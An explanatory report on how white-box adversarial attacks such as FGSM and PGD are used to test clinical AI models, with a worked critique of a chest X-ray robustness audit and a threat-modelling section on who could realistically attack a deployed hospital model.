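# White-box adversarial tests of clinical AI models as estimates of real-world risk

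## What a white-box test measures and what risk adds

A white-box adversarial test measures how badly a machine-learning model can perform when the tester uses the model's internal parameters to work out small, harmful changes to its inputs. Researchers developed the best-known methods on photographs and handwritten digits, and later applied them to models that process medical images, patient records and clinical notes. Accuracy usually falls, often steeply, and papers on clinical AI often report that fall as if it were the danger to patients. The two may match, but the danger also depends on who could attack the model in a working hospital, what access they would have, and what staff do with a wrong output, none of which a white-box test measures.

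### Clinical models in use

A clinical model takes in data about a patient and returns a label, a probability or a piece of text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that its developers adjusted during training to fit past cases. Once a hospital deploys the model, staff use its output in patient care, and the weights usually stay the same until the supplier issues an update.

A typical imaging model takes a chest X-ray and returns a probability of pneumonia. A model that predicts risk from records might combine a ward patient's pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results to score the chance that the patient will deteriorate in the next day. A language model may draft a discharge summary or assign billing codes to a doctor's notes. Research on attacks covers these uses very unevenly. In *SoK*, a survey of the security of healthcare AI, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found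 that 41.1% of the work concerned image diagnosis and only 2% disease risk prediction. Much of what we know about attacks on clinical models therefore comes from imaging.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position paper from university and industry security researchers, stresses that a model is a single component of a larger system. An X-ray, for example, goes from the scanner to an image archive, then through software that resizes it, and then to the model. The model's output goes on to a worklist or a radiologist's screen. A white-box test normally covers only the step from the model's input to its output.

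### What the attacker has

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. For example, someone might make each pixel of a chest X-ray that shows pneumonia a shade lighter or darker. If the model now returns "normal" while a radiologist would still see pneumonia, the altered X-ray is an adversarial example. An evasion attack produces inputs like this to fool an already trained model, whereas a poisoning attack tampers with the training data.

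A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have. Researchers focus most on the attacker's knowledge, which they divide into three levels. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which the next part explains. With grey-box access, the attacker has partial information, such as the architecture (the layout of the network without its weights), the pre-trained base model the developers started from, or similar training data. With black-box access, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs, as scores or labels.

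Definitions of white-box access differ. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute, NIST (2025), includes the training data in white-box knowledge and classes an attacker who knows the weights but not the data as grey-box. This report counts that attacker as white-box, because computing a gradient requires the weights but not the training set. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) draws the line in the same place because access to medical training sets is often restricted and an outsider would struggle to get them. It is worth checking what the tester had access to before relying on the label.

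An attacker without the weights can still develop inputs by attacking a surrogate model they own, then use those inputs on the target, which is called a transfer attack. The attacker can also submit inputs to the target and adjust them according to the output, up to a maximum number of queries called the query budget. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the query budget and limits on computing power and time as assumptions that directly affect the outcome of a robustness test.

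### FGSM, worked on a three-feature score

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which some software calls FGM. It is a one-step gradient attack:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

- x is the original input as a list of numbers (pixel brightnesses, say, or entries in a patient record), and x' is the adversarial example.
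- y is the correct answer for that input, and θ stands for the model's weights.
- J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y.
- ∇ₓ J is the gradient: one slope for each input value, giving how fast the loss would rise if that value rose slightly.
- sign throws away the size of each slope and keeps its direction, as +1 or −1 (or 0 where the slope is flat).
- ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any one input value. It needs units. A budget of 2 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255 is about 0.008 on a scale of 0 to 1.

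Here is an invented deterioration score with three features, each measured in standard deviations (SD) above the average ward patient. The score multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the products and subtracts 0.5. A logistic curve turns the total into a probability, and the system raises an alarm at 50% or more. This patient later deteriorated, so y = 1. The perturbation budget is 0.2 SD.

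| Feature | Weight | Original value | Slope of loss | Sign | Value after FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.28 | −1 | 0.3 |
| Blood lactate | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.53 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Systolic blood pressure | −1.0 | 0.2 | +0.35 | +1 | 0.4 |

The original total is 0.4 + 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, which gives a probability of about 65%, so the alarm sounds. For a logistic score, each slope is the feature's weight times (predicted probability − y), where the term in parentheses is here 0.65 − 1. After the attack, the total is 0.24 + 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.06, which gives a probability of 48.5%, so the alarm doesn't sound. If one SD of pulse is 20 beats a minute, the attacker has changed the pulse by 4 beats a minute.

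For a logistic score like this one, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the budget, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out. It moves the total by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 0.2 × 3.3 = 0.66. Random errors of the same size are much less harmful, because only one of the eight ways to move each of the three features up or down by 0.2 SD turns off the alarm.

The gap between the effects of an attack and random noise widens quickly with the number of inputs. A greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 inputs. Suppose a linear model gives each pixel a weight of size 0.01 and the attacker can change each pixel by 0.01. If every change pushes the total in the same direction, it moves by about 5, enough to take a probability from 92% to 8%. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel and the total typically moves by about 0.02. A model can therefore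 tolerate ordinary noise and still fail under an attack of the same size per pixel, so a test with random noise is a poor substitute for an attack.

### PGD: many small steps

Neural networks are not linear, so the slopes change as the input moves, and one large step in the initial direction may miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

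xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the input after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any value that leaves the budget around the original input back to the edge. On the deterioration score with α = 0.15, the first step lowers the pulse from 0.5 to 0.35. The second would lower it to 0.2, which is 0.3 SD from the start and outside the 0.2 SD budget, so the projection returns it to 0.3. PGD ends at the same input as FGSM because the slopes of a linear score never change direction. On a neural network the slopes can change direction between steps, so the two methods can end at different inputs.

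In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues examined how close PGD comes to the worst point. For each of five test images, they started it from 100,000 random places within the budget, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated worse points could exist. Accuracy under any real attack is therefore an upper bound on true worst-case accuracy. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for such tests, says that even attacks built for the specific defence give only an upper bound on robustness. That bound can be quite loose when FGSM is used on a neural network.

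### Two ways to count the errors

Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct inputs that the attack turns into errors. Because their denominators differ, the two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. The two models below are invented, and for simplicity the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one.

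| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 200 | 200 |
| Correct before the attack | 180 | 140 |
| Still correct under the attack | 108 | 98 |
| Robust accuracy | 108/200 = 54% | 98/200 = 49% |
| Attack success rate | 72/180 = 40% | 42/140 = 30% |
| Share of all images wrong under the attack | 92/200 = 46% | 102/200 = 51% |

Model B has the lower attack success rate and also the lower robust accuracy, because it was wrong more often before the attack. A hospital choosing between them on attack success rate alone would pick the model that makes more mistakes both with and without an attacker.

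The last row is there because some papers call that quantity the attack success rate. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) defines success as the percentage of inputs that a model misclassified after the change, including inputs it already had wrong. It reports white-box rates of 91.5% for FGSM and at least 97.7% for PGD and similar many-step attacks, averaged over four medical image datasets. The higher rates for many-step attacks fit the account above. The levels are hard to interpret, though, because the models were trained on everyday photographs and had no further training on the medical tasks, so they may well have misclassified many images before any attack. A reader needs the clean accuracy (accuracy with no attack) to separate those errors from the ones the attack caused, which is why reporting it is on the 2019 checklist.

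Averaging results across several attacks understates a model's vulnerability, since an attacker needs only one that works. *RobustART* (2021), a benchmark of image models, instead scores each image by its worst result across all attacks.

### From the worst case to risk

A perfect white-box attack would determine, for every test input, whether any change within the budget makes the model err. The result would be the model's worst-case performance under those allowed changes, which depends only on the weights, the test inputs and the budget. Risk to patients also depends on whether anyone attacks, what access they have, whether somebody notices the error, and what harm follows if nobody does. Two hospitals could therefore run the same model with the same robust accuracy and face very different risks.

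An attacker's level of access to a model can by itself greatly change the accuracy measured under attack. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained on small colour photographs to resist attack kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under black-box and transfer attacks.

It is harder to establish whether anyone attacks, and the best evidence comes from outside medicine. NIST describes a study in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by optimisation. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection. Both fields have plenty of motivated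 attackers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) adds that some published attacks would not get a real attacker what they want, and that for others it is unclear who would want to carry them out.

The phishing case also shows how white-box results can understate risk by leaving out crude changes that anyone could make. Cropping or masking can change some pixels completely, so it falls outside a small per-pixel budget, and a white-box test within that budget gives no information about it. An attacker may therefore do more harm than the test's worst case. White-box results can also overstate risk when the test assumes access that nobody has.

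An X-ray model might have a robust accuracy of zero but be used in a hospital where outsiders cannot reach its weights or images and a radiologist reads every image before treatment. A skin-lesion app might have a robust accuracy of 80% but use photographs patients send from home to set their place on a surgical waiting list, with no human check. Chang and colleagues name a higher place on such a list as a possible motive for patients to falsify their data. I expect most readers would worry more about the app, and they would be right to, even though it does far better in the white-box test.

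Worst-case testing still serves the two main purposes NIST gives for it, which are probing a system against worst-case adversaries and evaluating mitigations. Apruzzese and colleagues, who think the field relies too heavily on gradients, accept that nobody can rule out stronger attackers in the future. The problem is using robust accuracy as an estimate of risk. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) noted that the standard threat model was widely used although its relevance to real deployments remained unclear.

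Clinical papers often acknowledge the gap between white-box results and real-world risk, usually in a sentence or two near the end. In *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, a study of skin-lesion images, Gerhart and Iyangar (2025) call white-box attacks a worst case and say that real attackers often face more constraints, though transfer attacks and open-source architectures narrow the difference. However, the only attack in their methods section is a poisoning attack, to which the caveat about access to gradients hardly applies. In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) ran FGSM, a white-box attack, on a chest X-ray classifier and describe white-box access as "a condition that may overestimate real-world risk". They do not estimate by how much, and they leave black-box tests, larger cohorts and real patient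 records to future work. In place of real records, they used vignettes, which are short patient cases written for a test.

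## Reading a white-box result: a chest X-ray audit worked through

Gabriel and Yusuf published their X-ray experiment in May 2026, together with a small language experiment on 20 vignettes. The X-ray classifier's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 62.0% when FGSM changed each input value by 0.021. This is a good result to practise on because the study is small, its caveats are explicit, and it gives enough detail for a reader to redo most of the arithmetic. Gabriel and Yusuf warn that white-box access may overestimate real-world risk, which is a point about who could attack a deployed model. The first question is whether 62.0% is a good estimate of the worst case even for an attacker who has the weights.

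### The experiment and its counts

Gabriel and Yusuf started with DenseNet121, an image network with about 7 million weights, pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs called ImageNet. They gave it a new final layer with three outputs (COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal) and trained it further on 600 chest X-rays, 200 per class. By the fifth of ten passes through these images, the network classified all of them correctly. They then tested it on 50 other images per class from the same public dataset. They acknowledge that the small training set may have led to overfitting, where a network fits its training images too closely. They also say that working on one laptop limited the number of test images.

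The attack came from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library that calls FGSM "FGM". They used 15 evenly spaced budgets from 0 to 0.3, so the smallest one above zero was 0.3/14, or about 0.021. The percentages they report for each class at that budget convert into these counts:

| Class | Correct before the attack | Correct under the attack | Turned into errors, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
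| COVID-19 | 50 of 50 | 36 | 14 of 50 (28%) |
| Other pneumonia | 45 of 50 | 35 | 10 of 45 (22%) |
| Normal | 39 of 50 | 21 | 18 of 39 (46%) |
| All | 134 of 150 | 92 | 42 of 134 (31%) |

The figures in the last column are marked "at least" because an attack can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, and the totals don't show how often that happened. The 92 correct images are 61.3% of the total, the figure Gabriel and Yusuf give when they discuss defences. Their headline figure of 62.0% corresponds to 93 images, so they probably ran the attack twice. With 93 correct, the attack success rate is at least 41 of 134, also 31%. They don't report this rate, but a reader needs it to compare the audit with studies that report only that.

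The attack changed the model's classification of 14 COVID-19 images, 13 to other pneumonia and one to normal. The difference between these two errors would matter to a clinic, but overall accuracy doesn't show it.

### Recompute the interval

A score from 150 images is an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies that fit it reasonably well. Gabriel and Yusuf name the Wilson interval in their methods, but their range of 54.2–69.8% around 62.0% matches the simpler Wald formula:

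p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is 0.62, n is 150 and z is 1.96. The Wilson formula is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

and it gives 54.0–69.4%. Nobody would decide anything differently because of that gap. The choice of formula matters more near 0% or 100%. For the clean COVID-19 images, where the network got 50 out of 50, Wald gives an interval of zero width and Wilson gives 92.9–100%.

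The table gives both confidence limits for the clean score as 89.3%, so it shows no uncertainty. The Wilson interval is 83.4–93.3%. A reader who treats 89.3% as exact will think the size of the drop is more certain than it is.

The attack clearly lowered the network's accuracy. The network classified the same 150 images before and after the attack, so the uncertainty in the size of the fall depends on how many answers went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right. If 41 went from right to wrong and none went the other way, a 95% interval for the fall runs from about 20 to 34 percentage points. In the most extreme case the counts allow, the attack corrected all 16 of the network's original mistakes and made 57 right answers wrong. The interval would then be about 17 to 38 points, still a large fall.

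None of these intervals accounts for variation in training. Another draw of 600 training images, or another random start, would have produced a different network, and its accuracy might have fallen more or less. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) addresses this in its tests of software that detects and locates a target in CT images. The study split 30,000 images into five parts, trained five networks that each left out a different part, and averaged the attack success rate over the five. It also kept related images in the same part, so that a near-copy of a test image could not be in the training set. The attack was FGM from ART, as in the audit, so the additional images and networks make the estimate steadier but don't make the attack stronger.

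### Ask how hard the attack tried

FGSM takes only one step, so it can miss much of a model's vulnerability. In a non-medical example from *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), an image classifier's accuracy fell from 81.48% on clean images to 17.09% under FGSM at ε = 0.1, about a fifth of its original level. Ten steps of PGD with the same budget reduced it to 2.00%.

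The gap may be smaller on chest X-rays at a budget of 0.021, but checking this would require running PGD. Either way, 62.0% is only an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy for these images, so the audit can understate the worst case even if it overstates the risk from real attackers.

Gabriel and Yusuf are not alone in relying on FGSM. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes FGSM as the most widely used adversarial test and PGD as substantially stronger, but still uses FGSM as its main gradient test.

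The audit's results suggest that FGSM did not find the worst case. Gabriel and Yusuf write that accuracy "declined monotonically", but their table shows it rising from 62.0% at ε = 0.021 to 64.0% at the next budget, 0.043. Worst-case accuracy can't rise with the budget, because every change allowed at 0.021 is also allowed at 0.043, so at 0.043 it is at most 62.0%. Accuracy under FGSM can rise because the method pushes every pixel the full distance, and a longer push can carry an image past a region of errors. A tester can tighten such results without new runs by counting an image as failed at a given budget if it failed at that budget or any smaller one.

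At the other end of the table, accuracy is 34.7% at ε = 0.3, which the paper calls indistinguishable from random performance. But a good attack pushes accuracy well below chance, here 33.3%, because its aim is to produce wrong answers. A network that gives the same answer for every image would score 33.3% on this balanced test set, so 34.7% may mean only that the large steps ruined the images. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes a benchmark that ran nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths against 16 models. When each model was scored on its worst result across the attacks, accuracy fell below random guessing.

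### Check for masked gradients

FGSM and PGD both need a gradient that points somewhere useful. Sometimes it doesn't, and then the attack fails even though harmful changes exist within the budget. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it makes a model look more robust than it is. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven of them relied on broken gradients. The three authors defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, while keeping to the limits that each defence had set for its attacker. They also list five warning signs, which are easy to look for in someone else's results:

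| Warning sign | What the audit offers |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks do better than many-step attacks | Only a one-step attack |
| Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks | No black-box attack |
| Attacks with a huge budget still leave some answers correct | 34.7% correct at ε = 0.3, the largest budget |
| Random search finds errors that gradient attacks miss | No random search |
| A larger budget does not bring more success | Accuracy up from 62.0% to 64.0% |

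Two of the five signs are at least partly present, but FGSM's single full-length step could produce both on a network with good gradients, and the audit gives no way to tell whether it did. Ten steps of PGD on the same images would have filled in the first row and provided a lot of evidence about the last.

Masking can occur even in a network with no defence, as the audited network was when it produced the 62.0%. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found it in ordinary undefended networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. A classifier's last layer gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For one ballot image the logits were 49.2 and −48.6, so far apart that 32-bit arithmetic rounded the probabilities to exactly 1 and 0. With the usual loss, cross-entropy, the gradient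 for each logit is the predicted probability minus the correct answer, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the other. Here that is 1 − 1 and 0 − 0, so the gradient is zero at the last layer and at every layer before it. FGSM would add ε times zero and return the image unchanged, and the tester would count the network as having withstood the attack on that image.

The choice of loss function greatly affected the results. Mahmood and colleagues attacked 1,000 images that a network had classified correctly, using APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. With cross-entropy as the loss, the network still classified 16.8% of the images correctly at a budget of 4 grey levels out of 255, and 64.7% at 16 grey levels. When they switched to a loss that avoids softmax by using the gap between the logits directly, the network classified none of the images correctly at any budget they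 tried.

Rounding of this kind is probably rare in the X-ray network. Its average training loss ended at 0.014, which corresponds to a typical confidence of about 98.6% on the training images, and the ballot networks' confidence was far more extreme. Some images could still be affected, so a tester should count how many attacked images are identical to their originals, which takes one line of code.

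Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some models with masked gradients don't show them. Athalye and colleagues had also written that the list might not cover every case. It is safer to run several attacks that would fail for different reasons and to count the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack suite from 2020 does this by combining APGD under two losses with two other attacks, one of which needs no gradients. Athalye and colleagues ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps.

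*Auto-ART* rates gradient masking as a problem researchers are still working out, and no single procedure handles randomised, multimodal and agent-based systems together. A fixed image classifier with three outputs is one of the easier cases, and a suite like AutoAttack would be a reasonable next test.

Even a perfect search within a per-pixel budget would miss other kinds of change. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) argues that per-pixel attacks dominate chest X-ray research, and examines whether a classifier can fail on an altered image that remains a plausible radiograph. However, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* holds that a model that fails under small per-pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. The 27-point fall is therefore a reason to investigate further, even though the per-pixel budget doesn't match the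 limits on any real attacker.

### See what each defence was up against

Gabriel and Yusuf describe three defences at ε = 0.021. Blurring the attacked images gave an accuracy of 34.7%, and a majority vote over five flipped or shifted copies of each image gave 72.7%. The third defence was five steps of adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. They conclude that all three failed but give no result for the third.

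The blurring result is hard to interpret because nobody blurred the clean images. The paper attributes the result to blur destroying the fine texture the network relies on. If that is right, the network would also do badly on blurred clean images, and the 34.7% would mostly reflect the effect of blur. If blurred clean images scored 85%, the same 34.7% would point to an interaction between blur and the attack. There may also be a coding error. The function named in the paper, SciPy's gaussian_filter, blurs along every axis of the array by default, so if it receives a whole batch it will blend neighbouring images into each other. A run on clean images would expose that as well. The voting defence needs the same control, since flips and shifts may themselves reduce accuracy.

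The paper's methods describe applying the blur to images that the attack had already altered, so the attack did not take the defence into account. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* describes such tests as having very limited use. A fair test uses an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of how the defence works. Blur is easy to adapt to because the attacker can compute the gradient through it. Athalye and colleagues handle random flips and shifts by averaging the gradient over many randomly transformed versions of the image. When a defence includes a step with no useful gradient, they run the real step on the forward pass and use a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient.

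*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how much the choice of attack can matter. It tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification to try to remove the attack. One defence held up well against the standard attack, which uses gradients computed through the defence itself, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and attacks that used an approximation. Another, which reconstructed more realistic images, lost only a little accuracy under the same attacks. The standard attack alone would not have revealed this difference.

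This problem does not change the audit's conclusion on voting, because a defence that reaches only 72.7% accuracy against an attacker who ignores it will not do better against one who adapts to it. If voting had restored accuracy to 88%, the result would have meant very little, because the attacker ignored the defence.

### Find out what ε measures

Gabriel and Yusuf describe ε = 0.021 as a change of at most 2.1% of the full intensity range, or about 5.4 grey levels on a scale of 0 to 255. The limit may have been smaller than that, because of how they prepared the images. Networks trained on ImageNet take normalised inputs, so the tester subtracts an average from each pixel value and divides by a standard deviation, which is about 0.225 on a scale of 0 to 1. They normalised their images this way, then wrapped the network in ART for the attack. If ART received images that were already normalised,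 ε was in units of standard deviations, and the original image changed by at most 0.021 × 0.225 × 255, or about 1.2 grey levels.

The two readings differ by a factor of more than four. If the change was 1.2 grey levels, the network is more fragile than the paper claims, because a much smaller change produced the same fall. The largest budget would then be about 17 grey levels instead of 77, a moderate disturbance rather than a badly spoiled picture. The paper alone doesn't settle which reading is right. It lists a code repository, where a reader can check whether the normalisation happens before the images reach the attack or inside the model that ART wraps. Saved images would also answer the question, because the largest difference between a clean pixel and its attacked version would be about 1 grey level in one case and 5 in the other.

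The usual way to avoid the problem is to make normalisation part of the model, so that the limits apply to the original image. SecML's *Evasion Attacks on ImageNet*, a tutorial for another attack library, does this, and ART's standardisation step can do the same.

Normalisation can also interfere with clipping, which cuts off any values outside the valid range. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* describes clipping as an option for FGSM, and ART has a similar setting. After ImageNet normalisation, black is around −2 and mid-grey is around 0. If a tester sets the valid range as 0 to 1, clipping will flatten the whole darker part of the X-ray. Accuracy would then fall sharply at the smallest budget and change little over the next few. The audit's curve looks a bit like that, with accuracy going from 89.3% to 62.0%, 64.0% and 60.0%. However, an ordinary FGSM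 curve can have the same shape. The attacked images also reportedly look identical to the clean ones, which counts against a clipping error.

An attack with a budget of zero would rule it out. It should leave every image unchanged and reproduce the clean score, so if accuracy falls, something other than the attack is responsible. ART's PGD accepts ε = 0 for this kind of check, according to Safety CLI's copy of the library's release notes. The audit's table has a row for ε = 0, but its zero-width interval suggests that the clean score was copied into it.

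### Test ordinary noise separately

Gabriel and Yusuf argue that clinical models may already be in danger in routine use, even with no attacker, because differences in scanner calibration, JPEG compression and degraded transmission change images by about as much as their attack did. They cite two references for this, but one, judging by its title, is about detecting intrusions in computer networks. They didn't test random noise at the same ε or any real artefact.

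Their argument compares the sizes of the changes, but direction matters more, as in the earlier linear example. For a linear model with weights w, FGSM shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. If noise instead moves each input by +ε or −ε at random, the shift averages zero and has a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

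With n weights of equal size, ‖w‖₁ is n times that size and ‖w‖₂ is √n times that size, so the attack is √n times as strong as typical noise. The X-ray network takes 224 × 224 pixels in three colour channels, so it has 150,528 inputs and the ratio is about 388. But an X-ray is grey, so the three channels hold the same picture and scanner noise would change all three together. That reduces the ratio to √50,176, or 224. Equal weights also give the largest possible ratio, and if only one weight were nonzero, the ratio would be 1.

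A deep network isn't linear, so the gap has to be measured. Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020) measured it in *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*, using two open-source chest X-ray networks and 231 test images. They computed one harmful pattern for each network, added it to every image, and compared its effect with that of random patterns under the same size limit. The limits were 1% and 2% of the average image's brightest value, or about 2.4 and 4.7 grey levels.

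| Network | Limit in grey levels | Outputs changed by the attack | Outputs changed by random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.4 | 64.9% | 1.3% |
| Large | 2.4 | 77.1% | 3.5% |
| Small | 4.7 | 87.4% | 13.4% |
| Large | 4.7 | 85.7% | 19.9% |

Hirano and colleagues define their measure as the share of images that the network gets wrong. It must be the share of outputs that changed, because the reported 1.3% is lower than the small network's 7.4% error rate on clean images.

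The attack did far more damage than random noise in every row, though the gap is much narrower than the linear formula's upper limit. At 4.7 grey levels, noise still changed between one output in eight and one in five. The units of ε in the audit therefore matter. If the audit's attack moved pixels by 1.2 grey levels, these results suggest that random noise of the same size would do almost nothing. If it moved them by 5.4, noise alone might change a noticeable share of diagnoses, and Gabriel and Yusuf would have a better case than their own evidence shows. The networks are different, so this is only a guide to what a control run on DenseNet121 might find.

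Another result from the same study shows how misleading an attack's success rate can be without a control. When the researchers tried to push the small network's outputs towards "normal" at the lower limit, 64.9% of the attacked test images came out as normal. But 45.9% of the images with random noise also came out as normal, since 100 of the 231 were normal to begin with. A later paper, *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, also used random controls. It reports that patterns built from everyday photographs fooled a chest X-ray classifier about half the time at a 4% limit, significantly more often than random patterns did.

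The survey *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images* repeats the view that adversarial examples test robustness much better than random noise does. This is true for finding rare failures. A system that fails one time in a billion has a better than 99.9% chance of passing a million random trials, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out, but an attack might find the failure at once. If a strong attack can't break a model within some perturbation budget, random noise within that budget probably won't either. However, a successful attack doesn't tell us how often noise will cause an error.

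The effects of scanner and compression artefacts are harder to predict because these artefacts follow patterns that weren't designed to fool the model. A scanner with drifting calibration may brighten the whole image. In a linear model, brightening every pixel by ε changes the score by ε times the absolute value of the sum of the weights, which can be anything from zero to the full effect of FGSM. If all the weights have the same sign, brightening or darkening the whole image is the worst-case attack. JPEG compresses an image in small blocks, so its errors also follow a pattern and won't cancel as random errors do.

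The ballot study gives a measured, non-medical example. When Mahmood and colleagues printed and scanned ballot images without adversarial changes, the networks' accuracy fell from over 99% to under 90%. The printer had rendered grey as patterns of dots, which the networks had not seen in training. The same artefact also badly degraded adversarial changes, which weakened the attack.

The claim about routine artefacts could therefore be true for only some clinics, and it can be tested without gradients. A tester could take the audit's 150 clean images, save them as JPEGs at the quality a clinic uses, shift their brightness by a few grey levels, add random noise with several seeds, and compare the score after each change with the original 89.3%. A large effect would be obvious, but with so few images, a fall of two or three percentage points would be hard to tell from chance.

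## Deciding which attackers a deployed clinical model faces

A white-box test assumes an attacker who has the model's weights and controls the input image. A patient who photographs a mole at home controls the whole image but knows nothing about the network, while an engineer at the company that sells the network has the weights but may never handle a patient's photograph. Whether anyone has both depends on the product, and a hospital uses a threat model to work this out.

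### Writing the threat model

Chang and colleagues sort possible attackers on healthcare AI into patients, healthcare practitioners, companies that supply the model, third-party organisations such as insurers, and cybercriminals. A hospital can start by following one patient's data through the system and noting, at each stage, who can change the data and who can see the output. It can then enter this information in a table with a row for each group.

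The table does this for an invented cloud service that reads a hospital's chest X-rays and moves suspected pneumonia up the radiologists' worklist. The groups and most of the motives and access levels follow Chang and colleagues. The costs are rough judgements.

| Person | Possible motive | Knowledge of the model | Control over inputs | Query access | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Earlier treatment, or hiding a stigmatised condition | None | Almost none, since the hospital takes the image | None | Finding an accomplice |
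| Clinician | Billing for unnecessary treatment | Outputs only | Chooses which images to submit | Yes, through normal work | Job and licence, with a log of every submission |
| Vendor employee | Fraud with a clinician, or learning about patients | Weights, often training data | Images that reach the service | Unlimited | Job and prosecution |
| Insurer | Fewer or cheaper claims | Little | None without a partner | None without a partner | Recruiting an insider |
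| Outside criminal | Ransom or stolen records | Public information, more after a break-in | None before a break-in | None before a break-in | Breaking in |

A description of the attacker's motive should include which wrong output they want. A patient hiding a condition needs a false negative, and a clinician billing for unnecessary treatment needs a false positive. Papers often leave this out, though it can change the result a lot. Chang and colleagues ran a white-box attack on BiomedCLIP, a public model trained on 15 million pairs of biomedical images and text. Their imagined attacker worked for the vendor and helped clinicians make healthy patients look ill for insurance fraud. They ran PGD with a budget of 8/255 on 100 images that the model had classified correctly. The attack failed on 5% of the images when any wrong answer counted as a success, and on 32% when it had to produce a chosen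 wrong answer, as fraud would require.

Even the second figure doesn't measure fraud, because the categories in the test were types of image, such as brain MRI, bone X-ray and chest X-ray. Making the model label a chest X-ray as a brain MRI would not help anyone fraudulently bill for pneumonia.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that organisations usually allow someone both to query a model and to see its outputs, or allow neither. They recruited through social media, professional chat groups and personal contacts across many industries, so hospitals may differ. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a further obstacle for attackers, the "invisible system", whose ordinary users may not know that a model acted, when it acted or why. For example, a patient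 may not know that a model moved their X-ray down a worklist, and would struggle to refine an attack by trial and error.

The rows also need to be combined because, as Chang and colleagues point out, attackers can work together and gain each other's knowledge and access. Together, the vendor employee and the clinician have the weights and control over the images, as a white-box test assumes. An insurer has a lot of money at stake but almost no access, so it matters mainly as a partner to another attacker.

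Each product needs its own table. For example, if the service were a phone app that reads patients' own photographs and shows them a score, the patient would control the input, see the output and be able to try again with almost no effort or expense.

Estimates of what an attack takes should include time, skill and the chance of getting caught, as well as money. Research is of little help here. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that 27% didn't mention economics. In slides presenting the work, they add that only three papers gave a cost in dollars and none counted human effort.

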